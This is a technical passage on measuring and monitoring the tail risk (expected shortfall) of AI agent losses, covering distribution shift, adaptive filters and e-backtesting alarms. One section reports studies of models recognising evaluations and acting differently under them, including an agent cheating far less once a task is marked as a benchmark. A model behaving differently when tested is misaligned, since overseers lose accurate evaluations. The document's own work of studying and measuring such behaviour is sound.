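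In finance, analysts can estimate frequency and severity together, because their simulations give a loss in money for every case. *Computation of VaR and CVaR using stochastic approximations and unconstrained importance sampling* (2008) applies importance sampling to ES because a method that learns step by step would otherwise learn only from rare tail events. *Optimizing tail risks using an importance sampling based extrapolation for heavy-tailed objectives* (2020) likewise notes that ordinary sampling needs impractically many cases when the tail is narrow. With weights, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula becomes

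ES ≈ min over c of c + (average of w · max(L − c, 0)) / (1 − β),

where the average is over cases from the sampling model.

An AI tester could use the same formula by running the altered agent in a sandbox and assigning a loss to each outcome. The weights would have to cover the choice of task as well as the agent's replies, so the tester would need to know how common each kind of task is in real use. The tester would also have to work out the loss each failure would have caused outside the sandbox.

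## When the deployment distribution changes

A log reflects the conditions under which it was collected. If those conditions change, which statisticians call distribution shift, an estimate from it can be badly wrong about next month even if its sampling error is tiny.

### What changes after testing

New users bring tasks that earlier users never tried, and a new tool gives an agent ways to fail that didn't exist when the operator collected the log. An attacker who finds a prompt that works will repeat it and may share it, so a failure that ordinary use would trigger once in a million tasks could become common within days.

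The model changes too. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). It scored only one point above Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis' overall index but used about 15% more output tokens per task, so behaviour can change between models even when the average score barely does. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Neon also replaced an older model, Argon, in the Gemini app, so the system changed even for people who kept using the app as before.

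An operator who builds on a fixed version of a model gets more stability, but not for long. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dates from September 2025, stopped working on Anthropic's own platforms on 30 November 2026. According to an Anthropic help page, the company has deprecated most of its models about a year after release. Moving to a newer model can force other changes. Recent Claude models reject custom values for temperature, which controls how random replies are, so an operator who had chosen a low temperature can't keep it.

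### Models that recognise a test

Even if the tasks and the model stay the same, a test may give the wrong failure rate because the model recognises it as a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one with probabilities from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of the three closed-model developers did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar distinction in the internal activity of all six models it studied.

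A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily act differently in one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites mixed evidence on whether awareness changes behaviour. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

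For ES, the direction of any change matters most, and recent results conflict on it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in tests than in comparable real use, so ES estimated from tests like these would be too high. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the success rate in opposite directions.

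In a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) found the reverse. Adding one line that identified a task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative and tested the line in just one artificial environment. But if failures were five times as common in real use as in tests, caused the same loss and all fell within the tail, the true ES would be five times the estimate.

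cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. An operator needs to know both the direction and the size of this effect to correct a test-based ES.

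### How far back to look

Using only recent data seems the obvious remedy, but a short window contains few tail cases and a long one describes an older system.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day, losses follow a power law with a tail index of 2.5, and every loss grows by 10% a month as users give the agent more authority. The operator wants today's ES at β = 0.999:

| Window | Tasks in the tail | Standard error | Shortfall from old data |
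|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 12 | 28% | 2% |
| 60 days | 60 | 13% | 9% |
| 180 days | 180 | 7% | 22% |
| 365 days | 365 | 5% | 36% |

The last column is how far the estimate would fall below today's ES even without sampling error. Of these four windows, 60 days has the smallest total error, about 15%. The year-long window is misleading because its small standard error makes the estimate look precise when it is more than a third too low.

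Logging more tasks per day reduces the error slowly. The error from old data grows roughly in proportion to the length of the window, while the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks in it. At the window length that best balances the two, the total error falls with the cube root of the number of tasks per day, so halving it requires eight times as many tasks per day and a window half as long.

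Model updates are harder still, because they change the system all at once. Four models in seven weeks is about one every 12 days, so an operator who adopted each of them and discarded the old data would never collect more data than the first row shows. Anthropic's notice period matches the second row. An operator who ran the replacement model on every task from the day of the notice would have about 60 tail cases from it by the time the old model retired.

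### When known failures become more common

If the operator can limit how much conditions will change, the old data can still give an upper bound on the new ES. Suppose that no case becomes more than w times as likely as before. The excess max(L − c, 0) is never negative, so its average can grow at most w-fold. For every threshold c,

c + E_new[max(L − c, 0)] / (1 − β) ≤ c + w · E_old[max(L − c, 0)] / (1 − β).

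The right side is the Rockafellar–Uryasev function for the old distribution at a higher level β′, where 1 − β′ = (1 − β)/w. Minimising each side over c gives

new ES at β ≤ old ES at β′ = 1 − (1 − β)/w.

For β = 0.99 and w = 10, the operator therefore needs the old ES at 0.999. In the invented log of 1,000 agent tasks, the bounds are:

| Largest increase w | Level needed from the old data | Bound on the new ES at β = 0.99 |
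|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | $5,450 |
| 2 | 0.995 | $10,800 |
| 5 | 0.998 | $25,500 |
| 10 | 0.999 | $50,000 |

No smaller bound would be valid for this log. If tasks like the one that lost $50,000 went from 0.1% of use to 1%, they would make up the whole tail and ES would be exactly $50,000. If losses follow a power law with tail index a, the bound is w^(1/a) times the old ES. For w = 10, that is 2.5 times the old ES when a = 2.5 and 4.6 times when a = 1.5.

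To keep the same number of tail cases, the bound needs w times as much data as the original estimate.

Sometimes the operator can measure w. If the share of tasks with payment access rises from 20% to 60%, and the tasks within each group stay the same, then w = 3 and the bound is $15,700. Reweighting the log to the new mix gives the same figure here, because all the large losses came from payment tasks. If the growth were in harmless tasks instead, reweighting would give a lower ES and the bound would be needlessly high. Reweighting is therefore better for changes the operator can measure, and the bound is useful for changes nobody recorded.

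A model update or a clever attacker could make w very large. In experiments by Angell and colleagues, a rewording raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful reply 190,000-fold, to 19%. Covering a change that large at β = 0.99 would require the old ES for the worst 1 in 19 million cases.

### When a new failure appears

A failure that never happened under the old conditions has no finite w, so it needs a separate bound. Suppose that a share ε of cases turns into a new failure that costs B, and that losses are never negative. For any c of zero or more, each of these cases adds at most B to the excess. The average excess therefore rises by at most εB, and

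new ES ≤ old ES + εB / (1 − β).

If one task in 10,000 in the log's population became a $1 million failure, ES at β = 0.99 could rise by at most $10,000 (0.0001 × $1 million / 0.01), from $5,450 to $15,450. ES would be $15,449 if the new failures replaced tasks that used to lose nothing. At β = 0.999, the same failures could add $100,000.

We can also use the bound to find how rare a new failure must be for ES to stay within the operator's limit. Suppose that limit is $10,000, which is $4,550 above the old estimate. A $1 million failure would use up that margin if it occurred in about one task in 22,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower, the operator would need about 66,000 tasks without such a failure. That would take 66 days at 1,000 tasks a day. At its recent pace, Google would release about five more models in that time.

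If both kinds of change happen together, the bound is the old ES at β′ plus εB/(1 − β), which is $60,000 for the log with w = 10 and the new failure just described. The operator can't get w, ε or B from the old log, so they have to justify these values some other way or treat the calculation as a stress test.

### Adjusting a filter after each loss

Another approach adjusts the system after each loss to keep the tail average near a target, without trying to predict how the distribution will change. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a response filter. In 2025 the same four researchers chose one fixed filter setting and assumed that deployment prompts would resemble the calibration prompts. The new method changes the setting after every round and doesn't require that assumption.

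Scale losses to run from 0 to 1. In round t the filter setting is λₜ, and the loss Lₜ is, as before, the worst human rating among the responses that get through. The method also keeps a running threshold cₜ and computes the quantity inside the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula,

Zₜ = cₜ + max(Lₜ − cₜ, 0) / (1 − β).

The outer update changes the filter. With a target r and a step size γ,

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ − γ(Zₜ − r).

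The filter becomes stricter when Zₜ is above the target r and looser when it is below. With β = 0.85, r = 0.1, γ = 0.05, cₜ = 0.05 and λₜ = 0.5, a loss of 0.02 gives Zₜ = 0.05 and raises λ to 0.5025. A loss of 0.4 gives Zₜ = 2.38 and lowers λ to 0.386. One fairly toxic response therefore lowers λ by about as much as 46 mild ones raise it.

The inner update moves the threshold. It picks the c between 0 and 1 that minimises

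(the total of c + max(Lₛ − c, 0) / (1 − β) over all rounds s so far) + √qₜ · (c − ½)².

Without the last term, c would be the value-at-risk of the losses so far. The last term keeps c near the middle of the range early on, so a few unusual losses can't move it far. For β above one half, qₜ starts at (β/(1 − β))². It grows by 1 after each round whose loss is at or below the threshold and by (β/(1 − β))² after each round whose loss is above it. Because √qₜ grows more slowly than the total, the losses eventually outweigh the last term. The operator doesn't have to choose a step size for c.

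### Why the tail average approaches the target

The proof compares the total of Zₜ with what a single fixed threshold would have achieved. The regret after T rounds is

regret = (total of Zₜ with the thresholds actually used) − (lowest total possible with one fixed c).

By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the lowest total divided by T is the ES of the losses that actually occurred. Hence

realised ES = (average of Zₜ) − regret / T.

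Chen and colleagues prove that the regret lies between −¼√q_T and ¾√q_T for any sequence of losses. It can be negative because a threshold that changes over time may do better than any fixed one. Since q_T grows at most in proportion to T, regret / T shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. They also prove that no method of choosing c has worst-case regret that grows more slowly than √T.

It remains to show that the average of Zₜ is close to the target. Adding up all the outer updates gives

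average of Zₜ = r + (λ₁ − λ_{T+1}) / (γT).

The average can be far above the target only if λ has fallen very far. Once λ is below zero, the filter blocks everything and every loss is zero. With most methods that control an average loss, λ would then rise at once. Here Zₜ equals cₜ when the loss is zero, so λ keeps falling while cₜ is above the target. The upper limit on regret solves this problem, because cₜ would build up too much regret if it stayed high through a long run of zero losses.

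The effect is noticeable when β is high. With β = 0.99, a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.05, λ would still fall by about 0.8 in the first 80 rounds of a run that starts with no toxicity, because c starts at ½ and decreases slowly.

Putting the two parts together gives the guarantee

realised ES ≤ r + C/√T,

where C depends on β, the target, the step size and the ranges of λ and the loss. The losses don't have to be independent or come from a stable distribution. An adversary may even choose them after seeing the current filter setting. Comparable methods for an ordinary average have an error that shrinks like 1/T, and Chen and colleagues attribute the slower rate here to the difficulty of learning from rare events.

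### The toxicity experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2-3B's responses to prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. As in the 2025 study, a toxicity classifier replaced the human raters, and a retrained version of that classifier was the automatic scorer. The labels are therefore semi-synthetic, and the classifier and the scorer are more closely related than human raters and an automatic scorer would be.

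The team created distribution shift by changing how they picked from the candidate responses to each prompt. In the uniform regime, mild and toxic candidates were equally likely throughout. In the adversarial regime, the team picked the most toxic candidates increasingly often. The third regime added sudden jumps in both directions. The shifts followed a schedule and didn't react to the filter, so they were easier to handle than the adaptive opponent the theorem allows.

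At β = 0.85 with a target of 0.1, the realised ES settled near the target in all three regimes but fluctuated more in the two that changed. The filter stayed fairly stable in the uniform regime and became much stricter in the others. Results were similar for β from 0.75 to 0.9, although ES started higher when β was higher. These results exclude the first 100 rounds, when the threshold and the filter were still adjusting.

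For comparison, the team calibrated a fixed filter on the first 1,000 samples using their 2025 method. This filter was far too strict and kept ES well below the target in every regime. The experiment therefore shows that the adaptive filter avoided unnecessary blocking, but not that it prevented a breach that a fixed filter would have allowed.

The paper's second experiment divided a portfolio between American shares and government bonds. With a fixed division chosen on the first 1,000 days, tail losses eventually exceeded the target in the run from 1991 to 2001, and in the run over the full period to 2025 they rose dramatically during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method kept tail losses close to the target, with modest increases during crises. However, market losses are known by the end of the day and investors can nearly always move money into bonds, while many AI systems lack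 both such prompt feedback and a safe option that is nearly always available.

### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee requires a cap on losses and scales with that cap. If the cap is $1 million, an error of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale equals $100,000.

Feedback must also arrive before the next update. If a harmful response looks harmless for three months, the filter may loosen throughout that time. Having people rate every response that gets through would be expensive. If an automatic judge rated them instead, the method would control the judge's scores rather than the actual harm.

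The proof also requires a fallback with no loss. A chatbot can decline to answer, which the experiment counts as zero toxicity. But stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records may do damage. If losses can exceed the target even at the strictest setting, no way of updating λ can keep ES within the target.

Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee takes a long time to become useful at high levels. The paper's Theorem 2.6 limits how far the average of Zₜ can exceed the target. For β of one half or more, the leading term is C₁√(T + 1)/T, where

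C₁ = (β / (1 − β)) · (3/4 + 1/(4(1 − β))).

This is 13.7 at β = 0.85 and about 2,550 at β = 0.99. Setting the leading term equal to 0.1 gives the number of rounds needed to guarantee that much slack:

| Level β | Rounds needed in the worst case | Rounds needed if a share 1 − β of losses exceed cₜ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 19,000 | 3,300 |
| 0.90 | 86,000 | 9,500 |
| 0.95 | 1.2 million | 63,000 |
| 0.99 | 650 million | 6.6 million |

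At 1,000 rounds a day, the worst-case figures are 19 days at β = 0.85 and almost 1,800 years at β = 0.99. A slack of 0.1 is also generous, since it equals the target in the toxicity experiment. With that target and β = 0.99, the guarantee rules nothing out for roughly the first 8 million rounds, because its limit on ES is above 1, the highest possible loss.

These are worst-case bounds, and real runs may settle far sooner. The constant C₁ allows for a loss above the threshold in every round. If losses exceeded the threshold only at the intended rate, q_T would be much smaller, and the same proof would give the figures in the last column of the table. The toxicity experiment settled quickly at levels up to 0.9. But Chen and colleagues report no experiment at 0.99, and 6.6 million rounds would still take 18 years at 1,000 a day.

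The guarantee also covers the run as a whole, not each part of it. Over 10,000 rounds at β = 0.99, the tail is 100 rounds, so a realised ES of 0.1 allows ten responses with the maximum toxicity score, and all ten could come on the same afternoon. The filter becomes stricter only after a loss, so it can't stop the first case of a new failure. If that failure costs $50 million, the first case may be the only one that matters.

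A realised ES close to the target describes the losses that got through a filter whose setting kept changing, so it isn't a forecast either. The same figure could come from a safe model behind a loose filter or a dangerous model behind a filter that blocks nearly everything. An operator should therefore report λ and the share of blocked responses alongside the ES. Detecting that an earlier forecast is no longer valid requires a separate test.

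## Alarms that can be checked at any time

An operator who has forecast an ES of $5,450 will want to know as soon as that forecast becomes too low. A test at the 5% significance level limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% only if it is run once. If the operator tests new data every day and the forecast is right, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 79% after 30 days. Testing all the data so far doesn't help, because chance fluctuations eventually make an ordinary test significant if the operator keeps running it.

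*Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect in pipelines where a language model judges another system's output. A rolling 5% test, repeated at every observation, raised false alarms on 75% of the drift-free streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. Some of its apparent detections (16 of 60 and 10 of 60) came before the drift started.

### Evidence as a gambler's money

An e-process avoids this problem. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the forecast on every task, at odds that are fair or worse if the forecast is right. The gambler's money after t tasks, Mₜ, measures the evidence against the forecast. If the forecast is right, no betting strategy or stopping rule can raise the expected value of M above 1.

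Suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20. The expected value of M is then at least 20 times the probability of reaching $20, so that probability is at most 1/20. This result is Ville's inequality. An operator who raises the alarm only when M reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often they check M.

Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2022), in *E-backtesting*, built a test of this kind for banks' ES forecasts. Let v be the forecast of VaR and r the forecast of ES. Each loss L gives the statistic

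e = max(L − v, 0) / ((1 − β)(r − v)).

The numerator is the actual excess over v, and the denominator is the average excess that the two forecasts imply. If v is the true VaR, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives

E[e] = (ES − v) / (r − v),

which is above 1 only if the ES forecast is too low. The evidence starts at M₀ = 1 and changes with each loss:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ · (1 − λₜ + λₜeₜ).

The tester bets a share λₜ of the money and must choose that share before seeing the loss. Losses can depend on each other and follow any distribution, and the forecasts can differ from task to task. The test could therefore monitor a model that forecasts ES separately for each type of task.

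### Speed and patience

For the invented log of 1,000 tasks, the correct forecasts at β = 0.99 are $100 for VaR and $5,450 for ES. The denominator is 0.01 × ($5,450 − $100) = $53.50, so a $50,000 loss gives e = 49,900 / 53.5, or about 933. Any task that loses $100 or less gives e = 0.

A larger bet makes the evidence grow faster after a loss but shrink faster during quiet tasks. With a bet of 0.01, one $50,000 loss multiplies the evidence by about 10, but 1,000 quiet tasks beforehand would have cut it to about 0.00004 of its starting value. With a bet of 0.001, the same loss multiplies the evidence by only 1.9, but 1,000 quiet tasks leave 0.37 of it.

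The better bet depends on how wrong the forecast is. Suppose the $50,000 loss becomes more common than one task in 1,000 and the other losses stay as they were. Dividing log 20 by the average growth of log M gives a rough time to an alarm:

| New rate of the $50,000 loss | Tasks to an alarm, bet of 0.01 | Tasks to an alarm, bet of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | probably never | 7,800 |
| 1 in 200 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
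| 1 in 100 | 210 | 530 |

With the larger bet, a doubled failure rate would probably go undetected because the bet loses more on tasks without failures than it gains on failures. With the smaller bet, about 16 of these failures would occur before the alarm, costing the operator about $780,000 in total.

The operator can also split the starting dollar evenly between the two bets and add the results. The sum is still a valid e-process. Detecting the doubled rate would then take about 1,800 more tasks than with the small bet alone, and detecting the tenfold rise would take about 50 more than with the large bet alone.

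Wang and colleagues propose three ways to set the bet from past data. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (Wang and Yu, 2026) proves that if the VaR forecast is right and the ES forecast lies between VaR and the true ES, the best constant bet is below 1 − β, which is 0.01 at β = 0.99.

### A wrong VaR breaks the test

The guarantee requires v to be the true VaR, which an operator rarely knows. Wang and Yu show that using an estimate instead breaks the test. For any threshold v below r,

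E[e] = 1 + (F(v) − r) / (r − v),

where F is the Rockafellar–Uryasev function. When r is exactly the true ES, F(v) is above r for every v that does not minimise F, so any wrong threshold, too high or too low, raises the expected statistic above 1.

In the log, F is $5,900 at a threshold of $1,000, so the expected statistic is 1 + 450 / 4,450, or about 1.10. With a bet of 0.01, the expected evidence against a correct ES forecast would grow to about 2.7 after 1,000 tasks, so the 5% limit on false alarms is no longer guaranteed.

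A simple repair, based on the same equation, is to fix v in advance and set r to F(v) instead of ES. In the log, v = $0 and r = $5,550 give a valid test that needs no VaR forecast. But F(0) is only an upper bound on ES, so an alarm would show that the bound had risen, not necessarily that ES had. If at most 1% of tasks lose anything, which may be common for AI agents, VaR at β = 0.99 is exactly zero and F(0) equals ES.

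Another valid test counts how often losses exceed the ES forecast, which should happen in at most 1% of cases. Wang and Yu point out that this test misses tail losses that grow without becoming more frequent. If the $50,000 losses grew to $5 million, the count would stay the same.

### Testing without a VaR forecast

Wang and Yu's two remedies both calculate the betting product for many possible VaRs and keep the smallest result. Because the true VaR is among the candidates, the smallest product can't exceed the product for the true VaR, so false alarms stay rare. But the alarm can't sound until evidence has built up against every candidate.

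The simpler method assumes that losses are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, and that the ES forecast is constant. It uses an initial sample to find a lower confidence limit for VaR, then searches between that limit and the ES forecast. It caps the evidence at 40 and then divides it by 1.04 to allow for the small chance that the limit is wrong.

The other method lets VaR change over time. It assumes an AR-GARCH structure, a standard financial model in which the average and spread of today's loss depend on earlier losses. Once losses are adjusted for both, their VaR must be constant, although the rest of their distribution may vary. The ES forecast must also exceed VaR by a small margin. The method searches over the model's parameters as well as VaR.

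Wang and Yu tested both methods on 1,000 simulated series with β = 0.975 and ES forecasts 10% too low. With independent losses, 200 days of initial data and 1,000 days of monitoring, the evidence reached 10 in these shares of the series:

| Losses | Simpler method | AR-GARCH method | True VaR and parameters known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 73% | 60% | 84% |
| Heavy-tailed (tail index 3) | 10% | 9% | 14% |

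When the forecasts were correct, both methods reached 10 in at most 2% of series. Not knowing VaR weakens the test, but heavy tails weaken it far more. Even if everything else were known, four years of trading days would usually be too few to detect a 10% shortfall under the heavier tail.

Forecasts that start out too cautious also delay the alarm. In another simulation, forecasts were 10% too high for 300 days and then 10% too low for 500. With the AR-GARCH method, the evidence reached 10 in 23% of series with normal shocks and 4% with heavy-tailed ones, compared with 28% and 6% when the forecasts were too low from the start. An agent with a long safe record before a bad update would cause the same problem. The operator could reset the evidence to 1 at each update, but every reset brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm.

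In a test on daily losses of the NASDAQ index starting in 2005, the method's evidence against forecasts that assumed normal shocks reached 10 on trading day 363, in 2006. Three versions that also used the VaR forecasts took 480 to 714 days to reach that level. These results are encouraging for share prices, but there is no obvious reason to expect an AI agent's losses to follow an AR-GARCH pattern, especially when the model or its tools change overnight.

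### How many observations an alarm needs

In *On E-Backtesting*, Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026) simulated how long detection takes when the tester has a VaR forecast. They recommend lower alarm thresholds than Ville's inequality requires, such as 3.5 instead of 20 for a 5% test. With correct forecasts at β = 0.99 and 1,000 normal losses, the evidence reached 3.5 in 3.7% of runs and 20 in 0.16%.

For the lower threshold of 3.5, Ville's inequality guarantees only that the probability of a false alarm is at most 29%. The simulated rate is for 1,000 observations, and a longer run gives more chances for a false alarm. An operator who plans to monitor an agent indefinitely should be wary of relying on the lower threshold.

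Even with a threshold of 3.5, detection can be slow. Suppose losses are normal, the VaR forecast is correct, and the ES forecast includes only half of the true gap between VaR and ES, so it is about 6% too low. At β = 0.99, reaching an 80% chance of an alarm took 3,670 observations. With a threshold of 20, it took more than 6,000, the largest number tested. When both forecasts were instead half the true values, 46 observations were enough.

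The results at β = 0.999 are worse. With a tail index of 5, a correct VaR and an ES forecast about 31% too low, it took 4,952 observations to reach a 70% chance of an alarm at a threshold of 3.5. On average, only six losses in 6,000 exceed VaR at this level, and each loss that doesn't exceed it lowers the evidence.

### Raising an alarm and certifying safety

The alarm works even if losses have no upper limit, because a huge loss only adds to the gambler's winnings. Evidence that ES is below $5,450 would require the opposite bet, which wins a little on each quiet task and pays out on each large loss:

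Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ · (1 + λ(1 − eₜ)).

The gambler's money must never fall below zero, so λ can be at most 1 / (largest possible e − 1). If losses have no cap, e has no largest value, so λ must be zero and the evidence stays at 1. This matches the earlier result that no log can give an upper bound on ES unless losses are capped.

With a cap of $1 million, the largest possible e is about 18,700, so the largest safe bet is about 0.00005. Reaching 20 with that bet would take about 56,000 tasks with no loss above $100. With a bet of 0.01, two $50,000 losses in the first 160 tasks would be enough to raise an alarm. One advantage of certification is that v need not be the true VaR, because a wrong threshold raises the expected value of e, which only makes the opposite bet less profitable.

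Confidence limits that hold at all times show the same asymmetry. *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean* (Mineiro, 2022) gives a running lower limit for the average of nonnegative observations with a bounded mean. It works even if their variance is infinite, but a matching upper limit is available only in certain cases, such as when the observations themselves are bounded. For an agent that causes a loss on at most 1% of tasks, dividing the lower limit on the mean loss by 0.01 gives a lower limit on ES at β = 0.99.

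### Bands for a changing loss distribution

An operator may want limits on the whole loss distribution instead of a test of one forecast. *Time-Uniform Confidence Bands for the CDF under Nonstationarity* (Mineiro and Howard, 2023) gave the first confidence bands for the share of losses below every value that are valid at all times, even when the distribution changes in response to earlier losses. If losses are capped, the worst distribution inside the bands gives an upper bound on ES, as in Thomas and Learned-Miller's method.

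*Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) builds the bands from the order in which losses arrive. Each new loss splits the gap between two earlier ones, and the band at a given value widens with the number of splits around that value. A loss equal to an earlier one adds no split, so the method suits logs with many zero losses.

After 10,000 tasks without a failure, one version of the band limits the failure rate to about 7.4 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, if the operator sets its tuning constant to 2 in advance. The simple bound for a single check is 3 in 10,000. If no loss can exceed $1 million, these rates limit ES at β = 0.99 to about $74,000 and $30,000, respectively. The band's limits are higher because they hold whenever the operator checks, even while conditions change.

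These bands cover the average distribution over the whole run rather than the current one. A limit of 7.4 in 10,000 on the average would allow a failure rate of zero for 9,900 tasks and 7% for the last 100. The bands can also be useless, because if each new loss falls in the gap around the same value, the band there never narrows. Mineiro and Howard describe their own bands as "always valid and sometimes trivial", and some triviality is unavoidable without further assumptions.

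### Late and missing losses

If a $50,000 loss takes three months to surface, the log shows zero in the meantime. With a bet of 0.01, the evidence falls by 1% when it should have risen tenfold. Missing losses don't cause false alarms, because they can only lower the evidence, but they can prevent an alarm while harm is happening.

When the loss surfaces, the operator can replace the factor of 0.99 with about 10.3. The guarantee still holds as long as the operator doesn't change the original bet or forecasts after learning the loss. The corrected evidence is never more than it would have been if every loss had been known immediately.

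Leaving out tasks with no label is more dangerous. If people review mainly the tasks that look suspicious, the reviewed tasks will contain too many failures and may set off an alarm against a correct forecast. Reviewing tasks at random avoids this, but reviewing one in ten makes detection take about ten times as many tasks. The operator can also review suspicious tasks more often and divide each reviewed task's statistic by its chance of review. Both sets of bands have weighted versions for this purpose. Hultberg and colleagues also treat observations cut off before their final value is known, but their method requires knowing the rule for how the cut-off occurs, and nobody knows that rule for harms that users may never report.

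### Use on AI systems

E-backtesting comes from banking, and apparently no one has published a use of it to check ES forecasts for an AI system. Ruodu Wang, one of its inventors, writes that the idea applies to other fields whenever the forecast quantity has a suitable statistic. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues for sequential alarms on deployed models, including alarms for abrupt changes in safety and refusals.

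Researchers have applied related tests to AI systems, but to monitor other quantities. The e-process in *Who Drifted* tests for changes in the judge. It kept false alarms within its limit and detected all the drifts, as far as its budget for checking the judge allowed. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) monitors how often a set of candidate answers from a small language model omits the correct one. In simulated deployments, its valid designs kept the false alarm rate to about 4%, against a limit of 5%. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors whether a deployed credit model still correctly predicts how much loans differ in risk. By design, its test ignores errors in the overall level of predicted defaults.

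*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) warns about using these methods on real data. On its forecast streams, the assumptions behind the alarms did not hold, and one family of detectors fired in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The automatic response to the alarms also did damage. The paper recommends reporting how often an alarm fires on clean data, and notes that none of the available methods limits the damage from responding to a false alarm.
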